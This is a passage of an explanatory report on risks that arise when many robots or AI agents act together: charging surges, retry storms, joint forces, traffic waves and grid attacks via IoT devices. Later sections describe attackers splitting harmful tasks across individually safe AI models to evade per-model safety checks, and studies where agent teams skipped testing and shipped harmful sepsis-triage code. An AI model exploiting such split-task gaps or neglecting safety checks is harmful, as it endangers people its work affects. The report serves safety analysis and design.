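Walz called the stunt a denial-of-service attack, which means flooding a computer system with requests until it can't serve anyone else. Each order was valid and each car drove to a lawful pick-up, so neither the cars nor a check of the separate bookings would have found anything wrong. Walz also guessed that the stunt wasn't much different from the end of a big concert, as quoted in Futurism's *End of the Road*. That comparison suggests a good defence, which would also help after a concert or a fireworks show. A dispatcher can estimate how many cars the street can hold and turn round, send that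 many, and ask everyone else to walk to a wider road, without having to work out whether 50 customers are joking.

### How warehouse robots share a floor

Central routing should work best in a warehouse, because one operator controls all the robots, the map and the tasks. Researchers call the problem of routing the robots multi-agent path finding, and they usually divide the floor into squares and time into steps. At each step, a robot may stay where it is or move to a neighbouring square. Two robots may not occupy the same square at once, and two neighbours may not swap places, because they would collide on the way. The planner must find a route for every robot, usually with the lowest possible total travel time as the goal.

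Planning routes for many robots together is difficult because their choices multiply. A robot with four neighbouring squares can move to any of them or wait, so 100 robots have 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, joint choices for a single step. Planners therefore take shortcuts. One method plans the robots in order of priority and makes each new route avoid the squares and times that earlier routes have reserved. Another, conflict-based search, first gives every robot its own best route. When it finds two robots in the same square at the same time, it makes two alternative plans, each of which bars a different one of the two robots from that square at that time. It continues with the plan that has the shorter total travel time, and repeats the process until no conflicts remain.

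Real warehouse robots get a new job as soon as they finish the last one, so planners have to run continuously. The main measure of a planner is throughput, the number of jobs the fleet finishes in a given time. *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (Li, Tinka and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that makes continuous planning manageable by resolving only the collisions due in the next few steps and then planning again. In simulation, the method coordinated 1,000 robots that filled 38.9 per cent of the open squares.

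### When more robots deliver less

Avoiding collisions does not keep throughput rising as the floor fills up. A one-way loop 100 metres long shows why. Suppose each robot is a metre long, has a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and must always be able to stop before the place where the robot ahead is now. With a 0.2-second delay and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, as in the earlier stopping calculation but with no people on the floor, a robot at top speed needs a gap of 1.05 metres. If the robots are evenly spaced, the speed that the gap allows and the number passing a picking station each minute are:

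| Robots on the loop | Gap between robots (m) | Speed (m/s) | Robots passing per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3.17 | 1.50 | 22 |
| 48 | 1.08 | 1.50 | 43 |
| 60 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 41 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 30 |
| 90 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 19 |

Doubling the fleet doubles the output, up to 48 robots. Beyond that, each extra robot reduces the others' output by more than it adds, and 90 robots deliver less than 24 would, even though every robot's safety layer is working correctly throughout.

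On a real floor, the density at which output starts to fall depends on the layout, the planner and how long robots wait at stations. Crossings and queues usually lower it, since a robot waiting for a worker can block an aisle long before the rest of the floor is full. *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing* (Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in simulations, common human-designed layouts became congested with many robots even under the best planners. When a computer rearranged the shelves, some warehouses could use twice as many robots before congestion set in. An operator therefore has to measure the density limit again after moving the shelves.

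Planning time is another limit. In the 2023 League of Robot Runners, a competition for this kind of software, planners had about one second for each step. In *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings*, the winners, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describe test cases with 10,000 robots and others with robots on 97.7 per cent of the open squares. They name congestion caused by short-sighted planning as one of the main unsolved problems.

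In *Deploying Ten Thousand Robots*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) improved on earlier results by training a neural network to imitate a slower search-based planner. In simulations with 10,000 robots on six large maps, the network's throughput averaged 16 per cent higher than that of the search-based planners they compared it with. The hardware tests were much smaller, with ten real robots and 100 virtual ones in a mock warehouse.

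In July 2025 Amazon announced DeepFleet, an AI model for coordinating its warehouse robots, and said it would cut their travel time by 10 per cent. The paper *DeepFleet* (2025) describes four kinds of model trained on movement records from hundreds of thousands of robots to predict where the robots would go next. The two most promising kinds focused on how nearby robots and places affect one another. Such forecasts could warn a fleet manager of a jam before it forms, while the robots heading for it still have room to turn away.

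## Simultaneous demand for electricity and network capacity

A jam like the one on 4 July 2026, which drained the batteries of some Waymo cars, can send many robots to the chargers at once. Electricity companies don't build enough capacity for every customer to use everything at the same time, because that almost never happens. A street's cable might overheat if every household cooked, heated water and charged a car in the same hour, but their habits differ enough to prevent it. Companies size mobile networks and online services in much the same way. This planning can fail with a robot fleet, because a single cause can make every robot start charging or reconnect at the same moment.

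### How much power 1,000 chargers draw

Suppose 1,000 robots each have an 11-kilowatt charger and charge for three hours a day, at times unrelated to one another. Each robot then spends an eighth of its time charging. On average 125 of them charge at once and draw about 1.4 megawatts (MW). The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from its average, is

√(1,000 × 1/8 × 7/8) ≈ 10.5 robots

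The load exceeds 1.7 MW only about 0.3 per cent of the time. A 2 MW grid connection looks ample, since more than 181 robots would have to charge at once to overload it, which would practically never happen by chance.

Suppose a long outage leaves every robot with a low battery, and all 1,000 plug in when the power returns. Together they draw 11 MW, eight times the average and more than five times what the connection can carry, even though no charger exceeds its own rating. The depot's circuit breaker would probably trip and leave all the robots without power again.

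This danger becomes harder to see as a fleet grows, because the load becomes steadier relative to the average while the worst case remains eight times the average. Random variation is about 26 per cent of the average load with 100 robots, 8 per cent with 1,000 and less than 3 per cent with 10,000. An operator who sees this trend in its electricity records might reasonably buy less spare capacity for each new robot.

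Installing fewer chargers than robots limits the load, because 181 chargers can't draw more than 2 MW however many robots are waiting. The other robots then need space to queue.

### How robot fleets charge

Vehicles in real fleets don't charge at independent times. In *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge*, Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao (2026) note that Waymo's San Francisco service has relied mostly on one depot. They estimate that one of its electric Jaguars could empty its battery in about six hours of continuous city driving, and that recharging to 80 per cent takes about an hour. Cars that set out fully charged for the morning rush will therefore tend to run low at around the same time.

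Fixed charging rules can also increase the number of robots charging at once. Warehouse robot operators have traditionally sent a robot to charge whenever its battery is low, regardless of demand for its work. According to *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024), this can leave too many robots charging during a surge in orders.

Afèche and colleagues worked out a more flexible rule, in which a car returns to the depot at a battery level that depends on its location. In a case study based on New York taxi trips, taking battery levels into account raised profit by at least 10.5 per cent. Setting different thresholds in different districts might also stagger the cars' return. But the model is designed to maximise profit and mainly describes steady demand, so it doesn't show what happens when a whole fleet comes back after an outage.

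There is little research on the subject. Afèche and colleagues found no earlier work on how fleets that charge at depots should take battery levels into account. For warehouse robots, *Job Scheduling with Battery Recharging Constraints* (2026) cites a finding by Fragapane and colleagues that fewer than 4 per cent of planning papers deal explicitly with battery limits. *Fleet-Level Battery-Health-Aware Scheduling for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) schedules robots on shared chargers, but mainly to reduce battery wear. *Managing Charging Induced Grid Stress and Battery Degradation in Electric Taxi Fleets* (2025) comes closest to the problem, using a simulator that limits how fast taxis may charge based on the state of the grid. These are all models, and the best real-world precedent comes from solar panels.

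### The 50.2 hertz problem

Europe's grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (cycles per second). The frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use, and falls when they supply too little. Any device can measure it at the socket, so it works as a signal without a communications network.

German rules once required small generators on local networks, including rooftop solar systems, to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. Disconnecting one roof makes sense, since a frequency that high means the grid has too much power. But FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) warned that, with so many solar systems in Germany, a large part of their output could be lost in an instant.

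The European grid could cope with a sudden loss of at most 3,000 MW, according to NS Energy, and on a sunny day more than four times that much solar power could have disconnected. If a surplus of 2,000 MW had pushed the frequency up to 50.2 hertz, disconnecting 12,000 MW would have turned it into a shortage of 10,000 MW, with a high risk of a widespread blackout. This trigger was realistic, because the frequency in Germany had reached 50.2 hertz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again during a European grid failure in 2006, before the country had installed most of its panels.

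None of the equipment was faulty. The inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, were following a rule that required them all to switch off at the same frequency. DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* uses the case to argue for testing the whole system as well as its components.

New solar systems had to follow different rules from April 2011, but existing ones needed new settings. FNN counted about 315,000 of these, totalling 9,000 MW, after leaving out systems of 10 kW or less and those started up before September 2005. Technicians would have to visit most of them. FNN expected the work to take about three years and cost between €65 million and €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per system. By August 2014 the retrofit had reached 200,000 systems, according to pv magazine (2014), but it was running late because it involved so many owners, installers, manufacturers and network companies.

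FNN's two main proposals were that some inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises and that others switch off at different frequencies, depending on their type. It also proposed that inverters wait 30 or 60 seconds before reconnecting. Clean Energy Wire reports that gradual reduction has been mandatory for new inverters across Europe since 2018 and has helped to steady the grid.

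Germany also had the reverse problem, because plants with a total capacity of 27,000 MW would have shut down at 49.5 hertz, when the grid was already short of power. The economics ministry (BMWi) wanted the settings changed at about 21,000 plants, according to its *Grid-related ancillary services*.

Robots can also share thresholds, such as the battery level at which they go to charge or the minute when a cheap tariff begins. An operator can usually change these with a software update instead of 315,000 site visits, but an update can just as easily give every robot the same new threshold.

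### Attacks that switch many appliances at once

An intruder could also cause simultaneous demand on purpose. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated attackers who controlled internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters. In a small model of the western American grid, a sudden 30 per cent rise in demand disconnected every generator. The attackers needed 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters to cause this rise, which was only about 90 MW because the model was so small.

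Soltan and colleagues modelled the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak and found that a 1 per cent rise in demand overloaded some lines. As these failed, their power shifted to other lines, until 263 had failed and 86 per cent of demand went unmet. They also found that a sudden rise in demand could disrupt a grid's restart after a blackout. This case most resembles a robot fleet plugging in when the power returns.

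Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, replied that these simulations had left out protections that real grids have. When the frequency falls too far, a grid automatically disconnects selected groups of customers, sparing hospitals, before the generators start to shut down. An overloaded line also stays in service for a time that depends on how severe the overload is. Huang and colleagues included these protections in a model of a North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. Even attacks using over eight million air conditioners did not black out the whole system, although the grid split into separate islands or its protections disconnected some customers.

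*MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) later confirmed that attacks spread evenly across a grid rarely succeed. Attacks on three neighbouring points did much better, because distant generators could not deliver enough power to that area. But only five or six of the 9,139 possible sets of three points in the paper's model of the New England grid gave attackers a reasonable chance of success.

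Electric cars are larger loads under fewer control systems. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (Kuroptev, Steinke and Karangelos, 2026) reports that Germany has 11,201 operators of public charging stations, and that the 20 largest have 58 per cent of the capacity. In the paper's simulations, an intruder who controlled two operators could overload two to four transmission lines or transformers, depending on the weather and demand, while the grid's safety margin allows for one. The intruder could do this by cutting charging in one region and raising it in another, so reserves that cover the national total don't prevent it. The simulations assume that the chargers are very heavily used and that all the cars can feed power back into the grid, which may be true in the future but is pessimistic today.

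Kuroptev and colleagues propose dividing each operator's control system into separate parts that each control no more than 50 MW. With that limit, an intruder who broke into ten parts could overload at most one line. The limit required 86 parts across the 20 operators, compared with 70 when the division was tailored to the grid. The 50 MW limit might still be better, because regulators could apply it without modelling the grid.

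A robot operator's fleet manager can also start or stop many chargers at once, and a scheduling error could have the same effect as an intruder. Today's fleets are too small to threaten a national grid in this way. If all 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recalls charged together, they would draw 49 MW at 11 kilowatts each, or 224 MW at 50 kilowatts each, spread over several cities. About 273,000 robots would have to charge at 11 kilowatts to draw 3,000 MW, the loss that the European grid was designed to withstand. The more immediate danger is to the depot's connection and the local cables that supply it.

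### How retries keep a failed service down

Network services can also fail under simultaneous demand, and may stay down after the original fault has gone because a robot that gets no reply from a server usually sends its request again. By contrast, a car waiting in the queue for Waymo's remote assistants could not make another request.

Suppose a fleet's login service can answer 50 requests a second, in order of arrival. It fails for a minute, and when it restarts, all 1,000 robots send a login request at once. Each robot waits five seconds for a reply, then abandons that request and sends a new one.

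In the first five seconds the service connects 250 robots. The other 750 send new requests, which join the queue behind their old ones. The service then spends 15 seconds answering the old requests, which the robots have already abandoned. By the time it reaches the new ones, the robots have abandoned those as well. The service stays busy but never connects another robot.

The usual remedy is exponential backoff with a random delay. After each failure, a robot waits a random time before it tries again, and each time it doubles the longest wait it might choose. If the longest wait starts at four seconds, the 750 robots send requests at roughly these rates:

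| Retry | Longest possible wait | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 seconds | 188 |
| Second | 8 seconds | 94 |
| Third | 16 seconds | 47 |
| Fourth | 32 seconds | 23 |

No robot needs to know how many others are trying to connect. The waits grow until requests arrive more slowly than the service can answer them, which lets it clear the backlog. In this example, the service catches up after about a minute and a half, and nearly every robot is connected within about five minutes. Doubling the wait without randomizing it would work less well, because all 750 robots would retry at the same moment each time.

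The service can help by discarding any request more than five seconds old, but only if its designers anticipated the problem. It would then connect 250 robots every five seconds and finish in 20 seconds. Robots also differ in how long they can wait. A robot parked in a depot can be offline for five minutes with little consequence, but a car that has stopped in a traffic lane because it lost its connection should be allowed to retry sooner.

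### The Cruise stall of August 2023

Capacity on the radio link between the robots and the network can also run short. Suppose a mobile mast can receive 50 megabits per second from all the devices around it, and a stopped robotaxi needs 5 megabits per second to send video to a remote assistant. The mast can serve ten cars if nobody else is using it, but only two if a crowd is already using 40 megabits per second.

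Cruise described a shortage of this kind in San Francisco. Its robotaxis stopped and blocked streets in North Beach at about 11 pm on Friday 11 August 2023, then moved off 15 minutes later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco's North Beach streets clogged as long line of Cruise robotaxis* (2023). Several more stalled near Golden Gate Park, where the Outside Lands music festival was taking place. A police officer drove one away but could not take control of the others, and the street had to close, Fortune (2023) reported.

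Cruise first said that the festival had strained wireless bandwidth and delayed its connection to the cars. The festival was four miles from North Beach, however. On 16 August, Cruise said instead that the jam there began when a pedestrian deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped to wait for a remote adviser while other Cruise cars queued behind it, according to KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023).

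Cruise still maintained that limited bandwidth had slowed its advisers' guidance to several cars. Its statement links this delay most clearly to the cars near the park, where dense crowds also blocked them and field staff had to move some of them. Network congestion therefore probably prolonged some stoppages, but there is little reason to think it started the one in North Beach. Both explanations come from Cruise alone. Aaron Peskin, who represented North Beach on the Board of Supervisors, thought the difference hardly mattered, because either way the company's assistants couldn't reach the cars in time.

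There are few public accounts of warehouse or delivery robots stalling because they lost a shared service. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since a stalled warehouse doesn't block a public street and its operator has little reason to publicise the failure. Magazino has planned for this kind of failure by designing warehouse robots that release their brakes after several minutes without a network.

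### Random delays, ramp limits and staggered charging

In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require many car chargers to wait, by default, a random time of up to 600 seconds before they start charging or change their charging rate. The chargers must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, in case future rules require them. The owner can cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply when the charger is helping to balance the grid and has to respond at once.

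The government guidance *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (Office for Product Safety and Standards, 2022) explains that, without the regulations, many chargers might start together after a power cut or when a cheap tariff begins. The regulations cover chargers at most fleet depots, but not those of 50 kilowatts or more, which a robotaxi operator needs to get cars back on the road within an hour. They also apply only to chargers for cars and vans, so a warehouse robot's charging dock appears to fall outside them.

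With the default delay, the load from the 1,000 robots would rise by about 1.1 MW a minute instead of all at once, which gives the grid time to respond. It would still reach 11 MW after ten minutes, or after thirty with a half-hour delay, because none of the robots would have finished charging by then. If each robot needs a full three-hour charge, together they need 33 megawatt-hours, which a 2 MW connection takes 16.5 hours to deliver.

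| Charging method | Highest load | First robots ready | Last robots ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| All start at once | 11 MW | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes | 11 MW | 3 hours | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| All share 2 MW equally | 2 MW | 16.5 hours | 16.5 hours |
| 181 robots charge at a time | 2 MW | 3 hours | 18 hours |

The depot's connection could not supply the 11 MW in the first two rows. Charging in turns is usually better than sharing the power equally, because it puts 181 robots back to work after three hours. The fleet manager can also choose which robots charge first, based on their battery levels and the jobs waiting for them.

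A ramp limit controls how quickly the total load may change. At 0.2 MW a minute, for example, the depot would take ten minutes to reach 2 MW. The limit should also cover decreases, since 1,000 chargers that all stopped when a cheap tariff ended would remove 11 MW at once. It needs an exception for emergencies. The British regulator does not intend to enforce the random delay when a charger slows down to keep a site within its connection limit.

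Robots that are still working should return in stages, as chargers become free, so that they don't fill the depot and the streets around it while they wait. The operator also has to check that the depot has power. Waymo's facilities lost power during the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025.

After an outage, power may return before the network does. British chargers must be able to charge a car without a network connection, but the rules don't specify how fast. If a remote fleet manager schedules charging, 1,000 chargers that cannot reach it might all start at full power. A controller at the depot could keep their total draw within the grid connection's 2 MW limit without using the network. Alternatively, each charger could fall back to 2 kW whenever it loses contact with the fleet manager, which would also keep the total within 2 MW.

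## Robots acting jointly on objects and shared spaces

Unlike charging loads, which add up even when robots are far apart, forces add up only when robots push on the same thing. Each robot measures only its own share of the total force.

### Two permitted forces on one person

Suppose two robot arms are moving a wall panel and a worker gets caught between the panel and a wall. Each arm can push with up to 100 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 10 kilograms. Both push the same way at that limit, so the worker's chest bears 200 N while each arm's sensor reads 100 N. If the arms pressed from opposite sides instead, the squeeze would be only 100 N, because each arm would act as the wall for the other.

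The limit for steady pressure on the chest is 140 N. One arm is well within this limit, but the two together exceed it by 43 per cent. The limit comes from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, and *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces its table. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-2, adopted these limits unchanged. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, that edition has been a harmonised standard in the European Union since 7 September 2026, so regulators presume that a machine built to it meets the EU's machinery safety law.

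The limit marks the onset of pain, which researchers at the University of Mainz measured in 100 healthy adults, so 200 N would not necessarily injure anyone. The standard allows at least twice the limit for contacts shorter than half a second. But a worker with a wall behind them cannot move away, and two robot arms that stop and hold their positions may keep pressing. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, advises that if designers cannot rule out clamping, it should affect only the worker's arms and hands. By that advice, the example is bad design even with one robot arm.

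An engineer who assesses both arms as one installation should notice the problem. Zanella and colleagues explain that under the 2025 edition only an application, not a robot by itself, can count as collaborative. ISO (2025) also has separate clauses on multi-robot operation and simultaneous motion. The danger is greater when nobody has assessed the robots together, for instance when a planner sends two mobile robots from different suppliers to lift the same panel. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the companion standard for the robots themselves also excludes household products and service robots that deal with the public.

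Dividing the limit works better here than it did for the street with 20 parking places, because few arms can reach one panel and force can be divided into shares of any size. Two arms could each stay below 70 N. Unless they had information about when they were sharing a panel, each would have to stay below 70 N even when working alone.

Moving masses also add up. Zanella and colleagues derive the highest speed at which a robot may hit a person who is free to recoil:

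v = (F/√k) × √(1/m + 1/M)

where F is the force limit, k the stiffness of the body part, m the robot's effective mass and M the person's. For a brief blow to the chest, F is 280 N, k is 25,000 newtons per metre and M is 40 kilograms. The specification estimates m as half the robot's moving mass plus its load. If each arm has 20 kilograms of moving parts and counts half of a 20-kilogram panel as its load, m is 20 kilograms and the arm may move at 0.48 metres per second. But the person is hit by both arms and the whole panel, or 40 kilograms, for which the limit is 0.40. At 0.48 the force would reach about 340 N. The coupling can endanger the robots too, since Nguyen and colleagues warn that forces passing through a jointly held object can upset another humanoid's balance.

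These dangers follow from mechanics, and the figures describe no recorded accident.

### Pallets that close a passage

Unlike a force, which ends when the robots let go, a pallet stays where a robot left it, so pallets placed separately can together block a passage. Suppose a passage is 2.6 metres wide, with ten marked spots for pallets along each side. A pallet takes up 0.8 metres of the width, and a loaded robot needs 1.2 metres to get through. One pallet leaves 1.8 metres, which is enough. Two pallets directly opposite each other leave 1.0 metre, which is too narrow for a loaded robot and may be too narrow for an exit route.

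Every spot is allowed, so the outcome depends on the combination. If the robots choose spots at random, the chance that at least two pallets face each other is:

| Pallets on each side | Chance that the passage is closed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 4 | 93% |

A robot could prevent most of these closures by scanning the opposite spot before it sets its pallet down. This check fails if two robots set down pallets opposite each other at the same moment, or if the other obstruction is out of sight. In a storeroom with two passages, for example, one robot might block the first because its map shows the second open, while another blocks the second because its map shows the first open.

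Robots can also overload a floor without any of them exceeding its own load limit. If an upper floor can hold 10 tonnes and each pallet weighs 800 kilograms, the thirteenth pallet overloads it. Nothing on board a robot measures the total load on the floor. A fleet manager can order a robot to move away, but a pallet stays until something moves it. Like the panel example, this one is hypothetical.

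### How TERMES robots avoid building themselves into a corner

Robots can also coordinate by responding to changes that other robots have made to their surroundings. Biologists call this stigmergy, and termites build their mounds this way.

In 2014, Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal of Harvard University presented TERMES, a team of small robots that carry bricks, climb over the ones already in place and build a structure that a person has chosen. The robots have no central controller and don't send each other messages. Each senses only the bricks and robots near it.

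A TERMES robot cannot climb a step more than one brick high or push a brick into a gap between two others, so two placements that each look sensible can leave a hole that no robot can fill, making the structure impossible to finish. To prevent this, software turns the chosen structure into one-way routes and checks on the height of neighbouring bricks before construction begins. Any robot that follows these rules can add its brick without blocking later work, whatever order the robots arrive in.

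TERMES meets a condition on the whole structure through rules that each robot can check for itself. This is possible because the design is fixed and only the robots change the structure. In a warehouse, people also move pallets and the jobs change all day, so rules worked out in the morning may be wrong later that day.

### A few cars that influence many drivers

People respond to what robots do, so a small fleet can affect traffic it doesn't control. Dense traffic often forms stop-and-go waves, in which each driver brakes slightly harder than the one in front. If every driver changes speed by 5 per cent more than the car ahead, a slowdown of 2 kilometres per hour grows to 5 after 19 drivers. If the twentieth car responds only 40 per cent as strongly as the car ahead, the slowdown shrinks back to 2, so one such car in every 20 is enough to stop the wave from growing.

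*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes an experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. Human drivers produced a stop-and-go wave without any obstacle, and one controlled car damped it. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the wave returned when that car went back to normal driving at the end of the experiment.

In November 2022 the CIRCLES research project tested the idea on Interstate 24, a motorway near Nashville, with 100 partly automated cars among ordinary traffic. The researchers had modified the cars' adaptive cruise control, which normally reacts to the car in front, to use estimates of the traffic further ahead. Cameras along the road tracked every vehicle. The project's target, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), was to make motorway traffic at least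 10 per cent more energy-efficient.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that in one part of the test, a single car in one of the four lanes reduced both the swings in speed over time and the speed differences between vehicles. This is impressive because other drivers could change lanes to get past, unlike those on the circular track. The result is evidence about one car's effect on traffic flow, not about crashes.

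The researchers used this influence to calm traffic, but it could also make traffic worse. If the twentieth car changes speed by two and a half times as much as the car ahead, the slowdown of 5 kilometres per hour becomes nearly 13. A software update that made every car in a fleet brake late and hard could do this on many roads at once, even while each car kept its distance and obeyed the speed limit. The drivers who had to brake suddenly might be half a kilometre behind, far beyond the range of the car's sensors. This harmful case is an inference, because the Nashville test did not try it.

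### Plans divided among several robots

An operator can use a foundation model, a large AI model trained for many kinds of task, to plan the work of a whole fleet. The model breaks an instruction into steps and assigns some to each robot. A safety check on one robot's commands covers only that robot's steps, so every command can pass even when the combined steps cause harm.

This can happen without bad intentions, since a planner may split a job simply to finish it sooner. But someone could also exploit it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) recounts a precedent in software from 2025, when Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that attackers could combine individually safe AI models to carry out harmful tasks that neither model managed reliably alone.

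Even plans for one robot are often unsafe. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 23 language models as robot planners. The best planner failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 per cent of tasks, but its plans were dangerous for 28.3 per cent. In this test, an action counts as dangerous only in certain circumstances, such as putting a knife on a table when a child is near it. With several robots, one may create those circumstances and another take the action, so a safety check would have to follow both plans in the order the robots carry them out.

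Other benchmarks also judge actions or tasks separately. *CAPSafe* (2026) tests whether a household robot's action is safe in its context, and links each hazard to a particular action. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), with 23 tasks for robot arms, found that models sometimes recognised a hazard but still failed to complete the task safely. Few experiments, if any, measure the joint safety of several robots under a language-model planner. The closest evidence comes from software agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on a computer.

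### Diffusion of responsibility in agent teams

In November 2026, Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams. In their main task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

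Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model, and the researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's record on one task is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on another.

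The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer looked after its own module, and teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice harm or fix it. Accounting for those three behaviours removed 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage. The link was much weaker in the news task.

Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The remedy that worked best combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any part of the program. In a robot fleet, an independent supervisor might fill that role. All the models came from one company, and another Claude model judged the transcripts, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

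### Separate agents competing for a shared resource

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person. In its 77 scenarios, published in October 2026, agents shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. It compared a team whose members could message one another with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table gives average results for two of the five models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

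| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the computing budget runs, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the group order runs, information often arrived too late. One person's special request went to the agent placing the order in at least 94 per cent of completed runs, but that agent had the request in view when it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent.

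Teams do not necessarily do worse. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic team's score from 71 to 95 per cent, above its coordinator's. For the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 per cent of the failed attempts succeeded when rerun with this rule, compared with 46 per cent without it.

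Identical inputs can lead robots to make the same choice and crowd together. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents choosing between services that could complete at most eight of their requests. In some groups all nine agents received the same random number, and in others each agent received its own. Separate numbers reduced the amount of unused capacity. In two of the models, agents chose each service about as often with separate numbers as with a shared one, so the improvement came from agents in the same group no longer making the same choice together. The 50 robotaxis that all took the shorter detour crowded together because they, too, responded in the same way to identical inputs.

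### How far the agent studies apply to robots

The percentages do not transfer to robot fleets, because these agents handled text, code and bookings, with no contact forces and no onboard safety layer. The sepsis task also forced them to give up either safety or savings, whereas a warehouse fleet can often keep a passage open by taking a slightly longer trip.

The causes are more likely to carry over, because they depend on how an operator divides the work. A robot ordered to put a pallet on spot seven isn't assigned to check the passage, just as none of the programmers was assigned to test the whole program. A late message could also do more harm among robots, since moving a pallet or pushing an object is harder to undo than writing a line of code. Requiring the robot to read new messages just before it sets down a load would take little effort, though nobody has shown that this works as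 well on a warehouse floor as it did for group orders.

The coordinator's better results support using one planner with access to every robot's task. Such a planner could detect that two pallets would face each other, or that two arms were about to push the same panel. But if it fails to detect the danger, the mistake affects every robot involved.

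## Limits set for the whole fleet

A fleet-level limit caps a total across all the robots or restricts a pattern among them, such as how many have stopped in one street. Even a planner that oversees every robot needs such limits specified. Safety engineers have methods for identifying many of them in advance, so operators don't have to discover them all through incidents.

### Unsafe commands from the fleet manager

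Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), described in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), is one such method. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), engineers originally developed the older methods to predict accidents caused by a failed component, while STPA also covers accidents caused by interactions between components that are all working.

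Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Then they draw a diagram of who commands whom. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if nobody gives it, if someone gives it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it ends too soon or lasts too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe case could happen.

For a fleet, the diagram has to include the fleet manager as well as the robots. These are some unsafe commands it might give, with the limits they suggest:

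| Question | Unsafe case | Limit it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | It doesn't close a district to robotaxis when the traffic lights fail | Robots per zone |
| Given | It sends a car into a street where 20 have already stopped | Stopped robots per street |
| Wrong time or order | It restarts every car before the remote assistants are ready | Rate of restart |
| Lasts too long | It keeps a stop order in force while a fire alarm is sounding | Areas kept clear |

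An analysis of one robotaxi would miss the hazard in the second row, because "drive to this address" is a safe command for the car that receives it.

Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, applied STPA to a fleet of driverless haulers in a gravel quarry. Before a person can drive a hauler by remote control, the fleet manager must release it with an "Approve Checkout" message. If a software fault sends that message by mistake, the hauler stops taking orders from the fleet manager even though nobody else has taken control. The first brainstorming session on this one procedure produced a list of 15 unsafe commands.

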